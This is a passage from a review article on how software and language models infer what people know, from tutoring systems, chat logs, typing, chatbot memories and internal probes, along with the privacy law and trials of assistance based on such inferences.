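The program's estimates suggest why targeting made so little difference overall. About 35% of participants had already mastered all five skills, so they had no real weakness to target. Another 14% had mastered none, so any topic would have addressed a weakness. Targeting could make much difference only for the remaining 51%. In this group, people who studied their weakest skill solved 5.3 more equations than before, while those who studied a random skill solved 3.0 more.

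The researchers looked at this group only after the main comparison had found no difference, which makes a chance result more likely. The result also depends on the threshold they used to define mastery. When they raised it from 0.85 to 0.90, the gains were 4.2 and 2.7, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The experiment gives some reason to think that diagnosis helps people with uneven skills, but confirming this would require repeating the experiment with that group chosen in advance.

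### Right answers without understanding, and wrong answers with it

A system can predict well whether a student will answer the next question correctly just by knowing which questions are hard and how often the student has succeeded before. But even a perfect prediction that a student will fail doesn't show what the student misunderstands. Worden and colleagues give the example of a student who was asked how many batches of spice mix 9 cups of chili powder would make, at ¾ of a cup per batch, and wrote 27 instead of 12. Perhaps the student multiplied 9 by 3 and forgot about the 4, but most earlier collections of student records would have stored only that the answer was wrong.

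Predicting which wrong answer a student will choose would be stronger evidence of understanding how students think, but language models have had mixed results. The models that Worden and colleagues tested picked the most common wrong option on multiple-choice questions 47.9% of the time, compared with 35.8% for guessing. They did 15 points worse than guessing at picking the least common wrong option. Both tasks are about students in general, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can infer what an individual student believes.

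Right answers can also mislead. A student who copies from a friend will appear to know the material. In the worked example, two copied answers raise the estimate from 0.40 to 0.95, because the method assumes that someone without the skill answers correctly only one time in five. A student may also have memorized a procedure that solves every problem the software sets, without knowing why it works. Predictions about similar problems would stay accurate, so only a different kind of problem could show that she doesn't understand the procedure.

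Disengagement distorts the estimate in the other direction, making it too low. If a student who has the skill gets bored and clicks through three problems, getting them all wrong, an estimate of 0.95 falls to 0.21. Because the software counts those wrong answers as evidence that she lacks the skill, it may then assign her more of the exercises that bored her.

A learner's working steps can help detect this. In the algebra program, a low β may mean that the learner often gives up before reaching a solution, or that the program's assumptions don't fit how she works. Rafferty and colleagues point out that in either case, simply teaching her weakest skill may be the wrong response. They did not tailor feedback to β in the 2016 experiment, because people who give up may need encouragement as well as instruction.

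### Errors that differ between groups

An estimate can be less accurate for some students than for others. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) compared four kinds of tracing network on 15.9 million answers from Eedi, a mathematics platform. All four were less accurate for economically disadvantaged students, but only by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences between male and female students were negligible on Eedi, but three of the four networks showed a significant gender difference in a second, much smaller dataset. Developers therefore can't assume that a system that is fair on one platform will be fair on another.

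The effect of such errors depends on how the software uses its estimates. *Fairer but Not Fair Enough* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2019) reports simulations in which knowledge tracing was much more equitable than giving every student the same amount of practice, because slower learners could get more of it. But it could still treat students inequitably when its model of them was inaccurate. According to *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (2022), this inaccuracy can come from fitting one model to a whole population.

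The worked example shows how that could happen. Suppose the four values describe the average student well, but one group is less likely to have the skill at the start (0.10 instead of 0.40) and learns it more slowly (0.05 instead of 0.15). A student from this group who gets two problems right has a 74% chance of having the skill. The software estimates that chance at 95% and moves her on to the next topic, although about a quarter of the students in her position still need practice.

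## What chat logs, phones and chatbot memories reveal

Tutoring software finds out what students know by setting them problems. Most of what people type each day has another purpose, such as arranging a meeting or choosing a camera, and any sign of what they know is incidental. Workplaces, phones and chatbots collect a lot of this text.

### Estimating knowledge from messages

New employees often don't know which colleague to ask for help. In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) tested whether language models could work out who knows what from seven years of one company's messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Each model read the channels a person had joined, listed the skills and technical terms it found, and marked each as known, maybe known or unknown to that person. Twenty-seven people then rated their own knowledge of the listed terms from 0 to 100, without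 seeing the models' estimates.

The best of the seven models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was off by 21 points on average. The two Claude models were off by 27 and 28 points, and the three OpenAI models by about 33. Watanabe and Ishimaru don't compare these errors with those of a constant guess. If people's ratings were spread evenly across the scale, answering 50 every time would be off by 25 points on average, and picking numbers at random would be off by 33. A well-chosen constant would do better if most of the ratings were similar, which is plausible because the terms came from people's own work conversations. It is therefore unclear whether even the best model did better than a constant guess.

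The number of messages per person ranged from 3 to 10,819. The estimates tended to be poor for people who had written very few, but they were no better for people who had written thousands than for those who had written a moderate number. Watanabe and Ishimaru suggest that much of the text was small talk or scheduling, and that people know many things they never mention at work.

The instructions may have added to the errors by requiring a model to answer "unknown" when it found too little evidence that the person knew a term. Someone who knows a programming language well but has mentioned it only in passing would get the same answer as someone who has never used it.

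The ground truth is also weak, because people rated themselves. In *RecQuest*, Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2026) used a quiz instead. Participants judged 30 statements about bicycles, laptops, digital cameras, running shoes or smartwatches, then chatted with an automated shopping assistant. A short story described what they needed, such as a camera for photographing distant birds in flight, and they earned a bonus for finding the product the researchers had in mind. The researchers collected 515 conversations.

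People's ratings of their own expertise correlated only weakly with their quiz scores. Many who called themselves intermediate or expert did badly on the quiz. Self-described novices found the right product more often than self-described experts (44% against 36%). When people were grouped by quiz score instead, experts did slightly better than novices (40% against 36%), but with only about a hundred people in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

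Language models then read the conversations and sorted people into novices (the bottom fifth on the quiz), intermediates and experts (the top fifth). The most accurate was ModernBERT, a small model that the researchers had trained on other conversations from the study, which was right 52.4% of the time. About 60% of people are intermediates by these cut-offs, or somewhat fewer if many scores are tied, so always answering "intermediate" would probably be at least as accurate. ModernBERT gave that answer most of the time.

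A fairer measure here is macro-F1, which gives the three groups equal weight. Llama 3.3 scored highest, at 0.38, while random answers would score about 0.31. The models could therefore detect a little of what people knew, though newer ones might detect more.

The conversations may contain little evidence of expertise. Experts mentioned an average of 9.0 specific features, such as disc brakes, compared with 6.8 for novices, but experts also wrote longer messages and said more about how they would use the product. Features made up 63% of what experts said about their needs and 60% of what novices said, so a talkative novice could easily be mistaken for an expert. Kostric and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate knowledge from habits such as talkativeness.

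### Adding the rhythm of typing

In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) recorded how people typed as well as what they wrote. Forty participants, mostly university students, asked a chatbot questions about chemistry, computer science and business. They rated their own expertise on each of 1,270 questions, from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert).

GPT-4.1 then estimated these ratings from the text of the question and a summary of the keystrokes. For each word, the summary gave how long the person held down each key, the time between keystrokes, the number of backspaces and the typing speed. The table shows the average error in points. The figure for always answering "novice" follows from the number of questions at each level.

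| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1.60 |
| Best earlier method, which uses the conversation so far | 1.16 |
| Always answering "novice" | 0.95 |
| Keystrokes only | 0.79 |
| Text only | 0.49 |
| Text and keystrokes (ExPerT) | 0.40 |

The way a person types can clarify an ambiguous message. One person asked the chatbot to tell them everything it knew about two ways of scheduling tasks on a computer. From the text alone, GPT-4.1 classified the person as a novice who wanted an overview. When it was also given the information that the person had typed the technical terms quickly and without corrections, it changed its answer to "expert", which matched the person's self-rating.

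ExPerT clearly beats the constant guess, but it had a big advantage because the researchers gave GPT-4.1 ten other questions from the same person, with that person's ratings, before each estimate. A chemistry student who has called herself a novice on several computing questions will probably do so again. GPT-4.1's output sometimes included this reasoning. In one case, it wrote that the person's earlier ratings were "beginner" and that nothing in the typing justified a change.

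A better baseline would therefore repeat the person's usual rating for the subject, but the main comparison leaves this out. The estimates were worse when the ten examples came from other people. Park and colleagues also warn that fatigue, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment can slow someone's typing, which a system might mistake for ignorance.

A chatbot can also ask a few questions to find out how much its user knows. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) describes a system that does this. For each question, its human testers played someone with an assigned level of expertise and had a list of the concepts a person at that level should know. The assigned levels provide a clear answer key, but a novice played by a tester is probably easier to recognize than a real one.

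### What ChatGPT writes down

ChatGPT's memory feature saves short notes about a user and uses them in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the notes of 80 people who had requested their data from OpenAI and donated it for research. The data contained 2,050 notes about 65 of the participants.

ChatGPT had saved 96% of the notes without a request from the user. The researchers counted a request when the user's message contained a word such as "remember" or "save", so they may have missed requests phrased differently. OpenAI states in its documentation that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, and users can read and delete the notes.

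Of the 2,050 notes, 52% contained something psychological. Of these, 73% recorded a desire, 16% an intention, 14% an emotion, 11% a belief, 7% a piece of knowledge and 7% a percept, with some notes in more than one category. Only about 75 notes were therefore about what someone knew. One of them records that the user hadn't known what a Gantt chart was and had learned that it is a project-management tool. The belief category also includes people's values and their views of themselves, so not all of the notes in it concern beliefs about facts.

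GPT-4o compared each of ChatGPT's notes with the user's messages and judged that 77% repeated or paraphrased something the user had said, 14% were logical inferences, and 9% had weak support or none. In one of the weakly supported cases, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana. The study therefore provides good evidence of what ChatGPT keeps, but little evidence of how well it can infer knowledge that people haven't revealed.

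The notes also included sensitive traits. By the researchers' count, 35% of participants had health information in their notes, although OpenAI's policy is not to save such details unless the user asks. This figure is approximate because GPT-4o again did the labeling, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels only 74% of the time on questions of personal data.

### What a phone gives away

In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) tested what an ordinary app could infer about people who gave it common permissions. They built an app called Priva-See, which 465 people in the United States installed on their own phones. It collected contacts, calendar entries, the phone's current location and ten photos, favoring those that seemed likely to be revealing, such as screenshots and pictures in folders with names like "private".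 Two open language models from Meta analyzed the data, and the app showed each person five inferences.

These inferences were about people's traits and circumstances, and none of the study's categories covers what a person knows or believes about the facts. The most common subjects were location (25% of inferences), finances (17%) and relationships (11%). Another 8.5% were about medical conditions. One participant confirmed an inference that they had struggled with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and were taking the drug Concerta.

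| Participants' rating | Share of inferences |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

The most common single cause of error was a wrong assumption about income, for example when the models assumed that someone in a wealthy area was wealthy. The models also sometimes attributed a correct fact to the wrong person. They inferred from photos that one participant owned or rode a horse, but the rider was the participant's daughter.

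Radway and colleagues argue that a large company could do better because it would have more data and computing power. But the ratings have no baseline, and some of the inferences were vague enough to fit many people. Nearly a quarter were about "you or someone close to you". Showing participants some inferences from a stranger's phone would have revealed how often a statement seems accurate by chance.

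### User models inside the network

ChatGPT's notes are a user model that people can read. A language model may also form an estimate of its user while processing a conversation, without writing it down. Researchers look for such estimates with probes, small programs that learn to predict a property from a network's internal activity.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) used probes to test whether the internal activations of Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta, encoded a user's age, gender, level of education and social class. Two language models wrote the conversations while playing users with assigned traits. The probes identified the traits correctly at least 94% of the time, which seemed to show that Llama represented its user in detail.

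In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) checked how much of this the wording of the conversations could explain. He trained a simple program on their words and letter sequences, without access to Llama.

| Trait | Probe (% correct) | Wording alone (% correct) | Always giving the commonest answer (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98 | 98 | 25 |
| Gender | 94 | 92 | 50 |
| Education | 96 | 97 | 33 |
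| Socioeconomic status | 97 | 96 | 33 |

Anyone could read these traits from the text almost as well as from the network, so the probes' success doesn't show that Llama had inferred them, though it may have. Garg points out that the conversations were meant to display each trait, and that a proper test would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal it.

Such probes also work poorly on less artificial text. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 27,000 real chatbot conversations and 31,000 prompts designed to make models misbehave. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user, then tried to predict its answers from its internal activity. On a scale where 1 is perfect, probes trained on messages that openly stated a trait scored 0.99 on similar messages but 0.43 on this material. Probes trained on this material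 scored 0.70.

The researchers could also change what a model appeared to infer about a user. When they changed a user's inferred income from middle to low, for example, the model recommended cheaper travel. When they targeted one trait in Llama-3.1-8B, its answers about that trait changed 78% of the time. Its answers about other traits also changed 37% of the time, so the method is not very precise. Holmov and colleagues compared the probes with the models' answers about users, not with the users' actual traits, so these scores can't show how accurate a model's inferences are.

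Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, looked for a model's internal estimate of how much the other speaker knows. They had Llama 3.3 play both speakers in 28 conversations about planning a study. Each speaker was a high-school student, a junior researcher, a researcher or a professor, and neither stated their credentials. A probe at the best point in the network identified the other speaker's level 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 32% for a program that used only surface features of the text. This is better evidence than the trait studies provide, because surface features explain little of the result.

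The sample is tiny, though, and picking the best of many layers inflates the top score. Llama also wrote the conversations, so no real person's knowledge was involved, and the model may have recognized its own way of playing a professor.

Okamoto and Sarti also tested whether the network used this estimate. They took pairs of conversations that differed in one speaker's expertise and added the difference in internal activity to one of them. Doing this at layer 8 of 80, where the probe worked best, had almost no effect on the final layer. The same change at layer 36 had 86% of the full effect. Some of this increase is expected, because a later change passes through fewer layers. Still, a company that inspected a chatbot's user model at the layer where a probe reads it best might be looking at something the chatbot hardly uses.

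### Why inferences raise privacy problems

People usually protect their privacy by choosing what to tell and to whom, but inference weakens that control. Someone who lets an app see her calendar has agreed to share her appointments, but the app may infer from them that she is pregnant. It may also infer things about people who never agreed to share anything, such as a friend whose ultrasound scan is in her calendar.

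The same argument applies to knowledge. An employee who tells a colleague on Slack that she'll look into a problem hasn't told her employer that she doesn't understand the software. A program that infers this reveals something she may have had good reasons to keep to herself. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reports that the lead author of the ChatGPT memory study told Gizmodo that chatbots pose a growing risk because they act as adviser, friend, doctor and lawyer at once. Someone who divides their questions among four people gives each of them only some of that information.

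A wrong inference can do harm too. If the program underestimates the employee, she may lose a project to someone less qualified, and she can't correct an estimate she has never seen. The errors in the Slack study were large enough for this to happen often. An accurate profile of what someone doesn't know could also help a seller overcharge them.

Participants in the Priva-See study were comfortable with 66% of the inferences they rated accurate but only 27% of those they rated extremely inaccurate. One person whose income the models had overestimated worried that the tax authorities or a burglar might believe the estimate. Others were happy to seem richer or more successful than they were. When an accurate inference made people uncomfortable, they mostly said this was because the subject was private.

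People in the study also said, before and after using the app, how comfortable they would be sharing each kind of data. Their comfort fell for all four kinds, most for photos and least for contacts, which they had already been reluctant to share. About half (52%) said they would change how they grant permissions, 28% said they wouldn't, and 13 people said they would now be more willing to share.

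These are statements of intent, collected by researchers whose concern about privacy was obvious. No comparison group answered the same questions without seeing inferences. The questions also covered calendars and photos, not estimates of knowledge. People may well mind less if a chatbot notices that they are new to chemistry than if it guesses their income, but the study didn't test this.

### Defenses

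Dash and colleagues tested one defense, a program called Attribution Shield that rewords a question before the user sends it. For example, it would turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. They report that over 94% of the reworded questions no longer linked the sensitive information to the user.

The rewording changes questions a good deal. The best of the three language models tested produced versions that scored 0.59 for similarity in meaning to the originals, where identical texts score 1. Some change is unavoidable because the rewording is meant to remove information, but an answer to the more general question may be less useful.

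This defense would also do little to hide what someone knows. A person who asks "What is a Gantt chart?" probably doesn't know, and rewording the question can't conceal that without changing what she is asking. She could hide her identity by using an account that isn't linked to her, but the question would still suggest that the person asking doesn't know.

Other defenses are still proposals. Radway and colleagues want phones to show users what an app could infer from the data it requests, and to record which photos the app opens. They also want AI companies to forbid customers from using their models for invasive inferences. Watanabe and Ishimaru, who sent their Slack messages to outside AI companies for analysis, suggest that employers run the models on their own computers. That would keep the messages from outsiders but wouldn't protect employees from their employer.

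### What the law covers

General data-protection law covers much of what can be inferred about a person's knowledge, though no major privacy law has a specific rule about it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, including opinions and inferences. In the 2017 Nowak case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's exam answers are personal data, partly because they reflect what the candidate knows, and that the examiner's comments are also personal data.

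A stored estimate of an employee's knowledge of chemistry is almost certainly personal data, even if it is wrong. She can ask for a copy, as participants in the ChatGPT study asked OpenAI for theirs. This right is much less useful for an estimate that exists only inside a network while it generates an answer.

The GDPR gives extra protection to some kinds of data, including data about health, religion and political opinions, but knowledge is not among them. In 2022, however, the same court ruled that the extra protection also applies to information that indirectly reveals such a trait. A note that someone knows how to adjust an insulin pump might therefore qualify, because it suggests she has diabetes.

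California's privacy law explicitly covers inferences that a business uses to build a profile of a consumer's characteristics, including attitudes, intelligence and abilities. An estimate of someone's expertise would fit fairly easily under abilities, but an inference about a single false belief might not fit any of the characteristics the law lists.

The EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidance limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, which includes how a person types but not what she writes. An employer therefore may not use keystrokes to infer that a worker is frustrated, but the ban doesn't stop the employer from using them to infer that she knows little chemistry. The Act also classes AI systems that evaluate what students have learned as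 high-risk. This is the closest the Act comes to regulating inferences about what people know, but the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

Laws on mental privacy mostly concern measurements of the brain and nerves. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information it yields. California added neural data to its privacy law in 2024, but the definition excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, such as a chat log. UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology also addresses other bodily data, such as eye movements, that can reveal mental states. It isn't binding, and it would not cover an estimate based only on what someone wrote.

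## Trials of assistance based on inferred knowledge

Suppose a household robot sees somebody move a key from the right-hand drawer to the left-hand one while a woman is out. When she comes back and heads for the right-hand drawer, the robot can infer that she probably still thinks the key is there. It then has to decide whether to tell her that the key was moved.

The robot first has to work out whether she doesn't know the key was moved, or knows and wants the charger instead. It also has to judge whether telling her is worth the interruption. She will walk 7 steps to get the key if she looks in the right drawer first, and 1 if she goes straight to the left drawer. Telling her therefore saves 6 steps if she thinks the key is still in the right drawer, and none if she doesn't. If an interruption bothers her as much as walking 2 extra steps, the robot should speak when the probability that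 she has this false belief is above one third. It should tell her the fact she needs, "The key is in the left drawer now," rather than its opinion of her, "You seem confused about the key."

A trial that compares help based on inferred knowledge with no help can't show that the inference was useful, because a robot that announced every moved object, without considering what anyone believed, might do just as well. It would be better to compare it with help that ignores what the person knows, but few trials do this.

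### Correcting a player's controls

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) tested a way to help people without telling them anything. Participants played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently. Beginners often crash. The researchers assumed that beginners act sensibly given what they believe, but are wrong about how the craft moves, for example about how strongly gravity pulls on it. Since every player wants to land, a program can take the goal as known and search for the beliefs about physics that best explain the player's actions.

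The program then works out what the player expects her action to do and carries out whichever action comes closest to doing that in the real game. For example, if she thinks a weak burst will stop the craft drifting but it takes a strong one, the program fires a strong one.

The 12 participants landed more often and crashed less often with this help than without it. This is good evidence that the help worked, but weaker evidence that the program had inferred their real beliefs, since an autopilot that nudged every craft toward the landing pad might also have prevented crashes. A drawback of silent correction is that the player keeps her mistaken idea, because the game now behaves as she expects. If she later learns how the craft moves, the program has to detect this, or its corrections will turn good actions into bad ones.

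### Advisers for rescue teams

In the third experiment of ASIST, the US military program behind the Minecraft rescue games, AI systems had to give advice as well as make inferences. Teams of three searched a collapsed building in two 17-minute missions. A medic diagnosed injuries, an engineer could tell which structures might fall, and a searcher carried a heartbeat sensor. Some teams had one of six AI advisers, which sent short text messages. Others had a human adviser or none. The AI advisers received a live record of the players' actions but not the locations of undiscovered victims, so they had to help mainly by improving teamwork.

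*Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) reports that teams with a human adviser did not perform significantly better than teams with no adviser. In ASIST's previous experiment, human observers had been better than the AI systems at inferring what team members knew. More accurate inference alone therefore probably wouldn't have made the AI advisers useful, although the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

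The 13 teams that worked with Pynadath and colleagues' own adviser had the worst mission scores. These teams had also tended to score lower on earlier tests of game skill, and their adviser intervened less than any other. It estimated team qualities, such as motivation and coordination, but did not model the building or the task. The teams' low scores are therefore weak evidence about advice that depends on what each player knows.

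The adviser sent one message telling a player that they had not responded to a teammate's requests. Unanswered requests became less frequent after this message in 12 of 18 missions. But the adviser sent it only when several requests had gone unanswered, so some improvement was likely anyway. Improvement followed a different message, a reminder to help a player who had many unmet requests, in only two of 20 missions.

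*The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023) examined messages from all six AI advisers. About 14% of the messages mainly stated what a player seemed to be thinking or to need, such as help with a badly injured victim. Teams that received more of these messages tended to score lower in their second mission (a correlation of −0.29). Williams and colleagues suggest that players may have already known what was in the messages, or that the messages may have interfered with players' own understanding of their teammates.

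Another explanation is that struggling teams gave the advisers more reasons to send such messages. The proportion of such messages among all those a team received was almost uncorrelated with its score (−0.08), which weakens the case that their content did harm. Only an experiment that sent or withheld the messages at random could show whether they lowered scores.

The same problem affects the more positive findings in *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2023). Teams scored higher when more of one adviser's messages shared information (a correlation of 0.54) and when more of another's advised players on how to use their roles (0.68). Motivational messages from one adviser correlated with lower scores (−0.56), perhaps because many were generic; the most common told teams to keep going and do their best teamwork.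 Each adviser worked with only about 13 teams, and the researchers looked at many combinations of message and outcome, so some of these correlations are probably due to chance. They describe the analysis as exploratory for this reason.

ASIST researchers at the University of Central Florida are more confident. Their summary, *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, states that AI advisers could significantly improve performance, particularly in weaker teams, but gives no figures. Pynadath and colleagues' result for human advisers is a reason to be cautious about that claim.

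In the program's fourth experiment, two newer advisers, RITA and ATLAS, assisted teams that had to dispose of bombs. No player could carry all three colors of disposal tool, so players had to know what their teammates were carrying. The advisers pointed out gaps in the team's shared knowledge, and players could choose from a list of replies. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) analyzes 1,095 missions played by 276 people. Teams that scored well thought better of their own teamwork, but their scores had no notable effect on their opinion of the adviser. Players' opinions of an adviser are therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether it helped. The article also acknowledges that earlier, more controlled studies had produced no conclusive evidence that artificial theory of mind improves an agent's performance or its interactions with people.

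### Robots that correct a false belief

*An Implemented Theory of Mind to Improve Human-Robot Shared Plans Execution* (Devin and Alami, 2016) describes a robot that tracks which steps of a shared plan its partner has seen. If she leaves the room while the robot clears a table, the robot can infer that she doesn't know the table is clear. It tells her what she missed only when she needs to know it for her part of the plan.

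Recent studies of assistance based on inferred knowledge have mostly used simulated partners. Kolb, Garg and colleagues checked their household robot's estimates only against simulated people, and the partners in the EnactToM benchmark were other AI agents. It is hard to find trials that measure whether real people finish household tasks sooner when a robot corrects their false beliefs.

A trial of a robot that infers what people know would need to compare it with one that announces every change and one that says nothing. In a tidy kitchen where objects rarely move, announcing every change would cause few interruptions, so inference would add almost nothing. It should help more in a busy workshop, where most changes are irrelevant to any one person.

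### Answers fitted to what the user knows

Chatbots have to decide how much to explain, but usually not whether to interrupt, because the user has already asked a question. In the typing study by Park and colleagues, participants also rated the chatbot's answers from 1 to 5. For each question, they saw an ordinary answer and one written for their level of expertise. The ordinary answers averaged 3.71 and the tailored ones 4.36. This difference is the study's headline result, but the chatbot used the level of expertise each person reported, not one it had inferred.

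In a follow-up that did test inference, 16 of the same people rated three answers to questions they had asked before: one written without information about their expertise, one written for the level they had reported, and one written for the level the system had inferred from their words and typing.

| Self-reported level | No information | Reported level | Inferred level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 3.60 | 4.08 | 4.02 |
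| Beginner | 3.49 | 4.15 | 3.96 |
| Intermediate | 3.66 | 3.67 | 3.83 |
| Proficient | 3.57 | 3.89 | 3.91 |
| Expert | 3.52 | 4.28 | 4.12 |
| All questions | 3.59 | 4.01 | 3.98 |

Overall, inferring people's knowledge achieved about nine tenths of the improvement gained by using their own reports. This is the most direct evidence that real users prefer answers based on an estimate of what they know. However, the instructions for the adapted answers also included guidance on detail, terminology and complexity, which may have improved the writing regardless of the user's level. Testing answers deliberately written for the wrong level would have shown how much matching the user's level mattered. Treating everyone as a novice would have been an even simpler comparison, since more than half of the 522 questions came from self-described novices.

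People may also prefer an answer without learning more from it. For *KNOWSIM*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 705 conversations between real people and AI assistants, some about competition mathematics and others about professional fields. In the mathematics sessions, participants took a test before and after the conversation. Across 123 people, those who rated their conversations more highly tended to learn less (a correlation of −0.27). The relationship is weak and doesn't show that pleasant conversations prevent learning, but it means higher ratings can't be taken as evidence of better understanding.

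Some participants talked to three versions of the same model. An adaptive version re-estimated the person's level at every turn and gave novices one idea at a time. A comprehensive version explained everything at length, and a Socratic version mostly asked questions. Most trials lack a comparison like the comprehensive version, which helps without considering what the person knows. In the mathematics sessions, novices gained on average only 12% of the marks still available to them, and advanced participants 4%. These averages combine all three versions, so they don't show whether adapting to the person helped.

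### Results with simulated learners

Lee and colleagues also built a simulated learner, KnowSim. It represents a topic as a network of concepts, some of which a learner must understand before others. The learner is at one of four levels on each concept: unaware of it, struggling with it, partly familiar with it or sure of it. A good explanation moves a concept up one level, unless the learner lacks the background for it or the answer contains too much at once.

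In tests of nine language models with KnowSim, 65% of the concepts explained to simulated novices were wasted, because the learner lacked the background (37%) or was overloaded (28%). Simulated advanced learners already knew 89% of the concepts explained to them. DeepSeek V4 taught novices the most but was among the worst for overload, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first overall with advanced learners.

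These percentages depend on the rules of the simulation. A simulated novice can't fully grasp a concept without its prerequisites, however clear the explanation is, and never forgets anything during a session. Real people might understand the main point anyway, or look up a missing term. Still, when real participants clearly favored one assistant over another on some measure, KnowSim's results favored the same one in 73–74% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The results matched participants' preferences most often for novices. KnowSim can therefore help choose which assistants to test on people, but it can't replace those tests.

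### When the estimate is wrong

An assistant that underestimates an expert wastes her time and may annoy her, but she can usually skip what she already knows. A novice whose knowledge is overestimated may be unable to follow at all, and she may not know which idea she is missing, so she can't easily ask for it. The adaptive assistant in the KnowSim study accounted for this difference, because it was instructed to treat people as novices when the evidence was unclear.

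Leaving out something important is even more dangerous. Suppose a chatbot infers from a man's confident use of medical terms that he is a doctor, and so doesn't warn him that two drugs are unsafe together. If he picked up the terms from a leaflet, nothing in the answer would show him that the chatbot had misjudged him. A safer assistant would use its estimate of the user's knowledge to choose the wording and the amount of background, but give essential warnings to everyone, since an expert loses only a few seconds reading one she didn't need.

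Average satisfaction can hide harmful omissions. If 99 people like their shorter answers and one isn't given a warning they needed, the average rating will still rise. A trial of adapted answers should therefore record what the assistant left out and whether the person needed it.

### Asking instead of inferring

A chatbot can often avoid a wrong guess about what a user knows by asking her. Suppose a background explanation takes 2 minutes to read, and a user who needs it but doesn't get it loses 6 minutes. Suppose also that asking takes half a minute and she answers correctly. The table shows the average minutes lost under each policy.

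| Probability that she needs the background | Leave it out | Always explain | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 5.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

With these figures, asking is best when the probability is between 12.5% and 75%. An estimate from the person's earlier messages may be accurate enough to make a question unnecessary, and when it isn't, the assistant can ask.

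The system in *Clarify User Expertise* asks an average of 1.2 questions before it answers. With GPT-4o, it identified which of five expertise levels its human testers had been told to play 69% of the time on one set of questions and 77% on another. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, the figures were 67% and 56%. A method that inferred expertise from conversation histories scored 16–20%, no better than guessing. But the researchers built those histories from the question sets, so they could hardly contain evidence of a tester's assigned level. The results show that asking provides useful information, but they don't fairly compare it with inference from a real user's own messages.

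Park and colleagues' results don't settle the choice either. Their system usually worked from ten of the person's own earlier ratings, so it had already asked a good deal. The results do suggest that a chatbot may not need to ask again every time.

The way an assistant phrases its questions also affects how satisfied users are and how much it learns from their answers. In tests with simulated users, satisfaction fell when the researchers removed the part of the system that decided how to phrase questions. Questions that were too hard tended to frustrate users more than easier ones did. A person may also misjudge her own expertise, so "What do you already know about this?" can be more informative than "Are you an expert?" "Do you know where the key is?" is an especially poor question for someone who is wrong about where it is, because she will sincerely say yes. Asking "Where do you think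 it is?" would reveal the mistake.

*Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar trade-off into a chatbot for health counseling. For each possible move, the program estimates how uncertain it would remain about the user and how far the user's likely reply would be from the one it prefers. It adds these two penalties and picks the move with the lowest total. The chatbot did better than other methods on benchmarks of counseling conversations, but it estimated states such as readiness to act, not factual knowledge. The rule can also favor a question whose answer would not change what the chatbot does next, which the calculation with minutes would count as wasted time.

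### Learning through interaction

In *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, Jung (2026) argues that roboticists rely too heavily on inferring hidden mental states. The usual approach treats behavior as a coded message that a detached observer can read to learn what is in someone's mind. Drawing on sociologists who study conversation, Jung holds that much of a behavior's meaning depends on how others respond to it. A raised hand in a hallway might be a greeting or a request to stop, and the two people involved settle which it is by what they do next.

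On this view, a robot should treat its own actions partly as probes. It might start to hand someone a cup, see whether she reaches for it, and pull back if she doesn't. Jung wants designers to focus more on keeping an interaction going and repairing misunderstandings, and less on modeling the person's mind in detail. Jung accepts that theory of mind inference suits some situations, but claims that robots built around it will eventually stop improving at the rest.

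Jung's argument fits several of the trials. The ASIST advisers mostly watched and sent messages, and in the third experiment, stating what a player seemed to think had no clear benefit. A chatbot that asks a question before explaining gets evidence that watching alone could not provide. But Jung's paper is conceptual and does not compare a robot designed this way with one that infers beliefs.

A defender of inference can reply that probing is a form of inference. A robot that offers a cup and watches the response collects evidence about what the person wants, and a POMDP can already represent actions taken mainly for the information they produce. One of Jung's own examples, a self-driving car designed by Sadigh and colleagues in 2016, also lends some support to this reply. The car affects other drivers' behavior and plans around their reactions. Jung presents the design as a model of social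 dynamics rather than internal states, but the car predicts those reactions using an estimate of what drivers want, learned from recorded driving.

Interaction also can't replace an estimate of what someone believes when they have no reason to suspect a problem. The woman walking to the wrong drawer isn't confused, so she won't ask for help. To warn her before she gets there, the robot has to infer that she doesn't know the object was moved, rather than wait for the interaction to break down. Her reply can then show whether the robot was right.

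## Manipulation that exploits what people do not know

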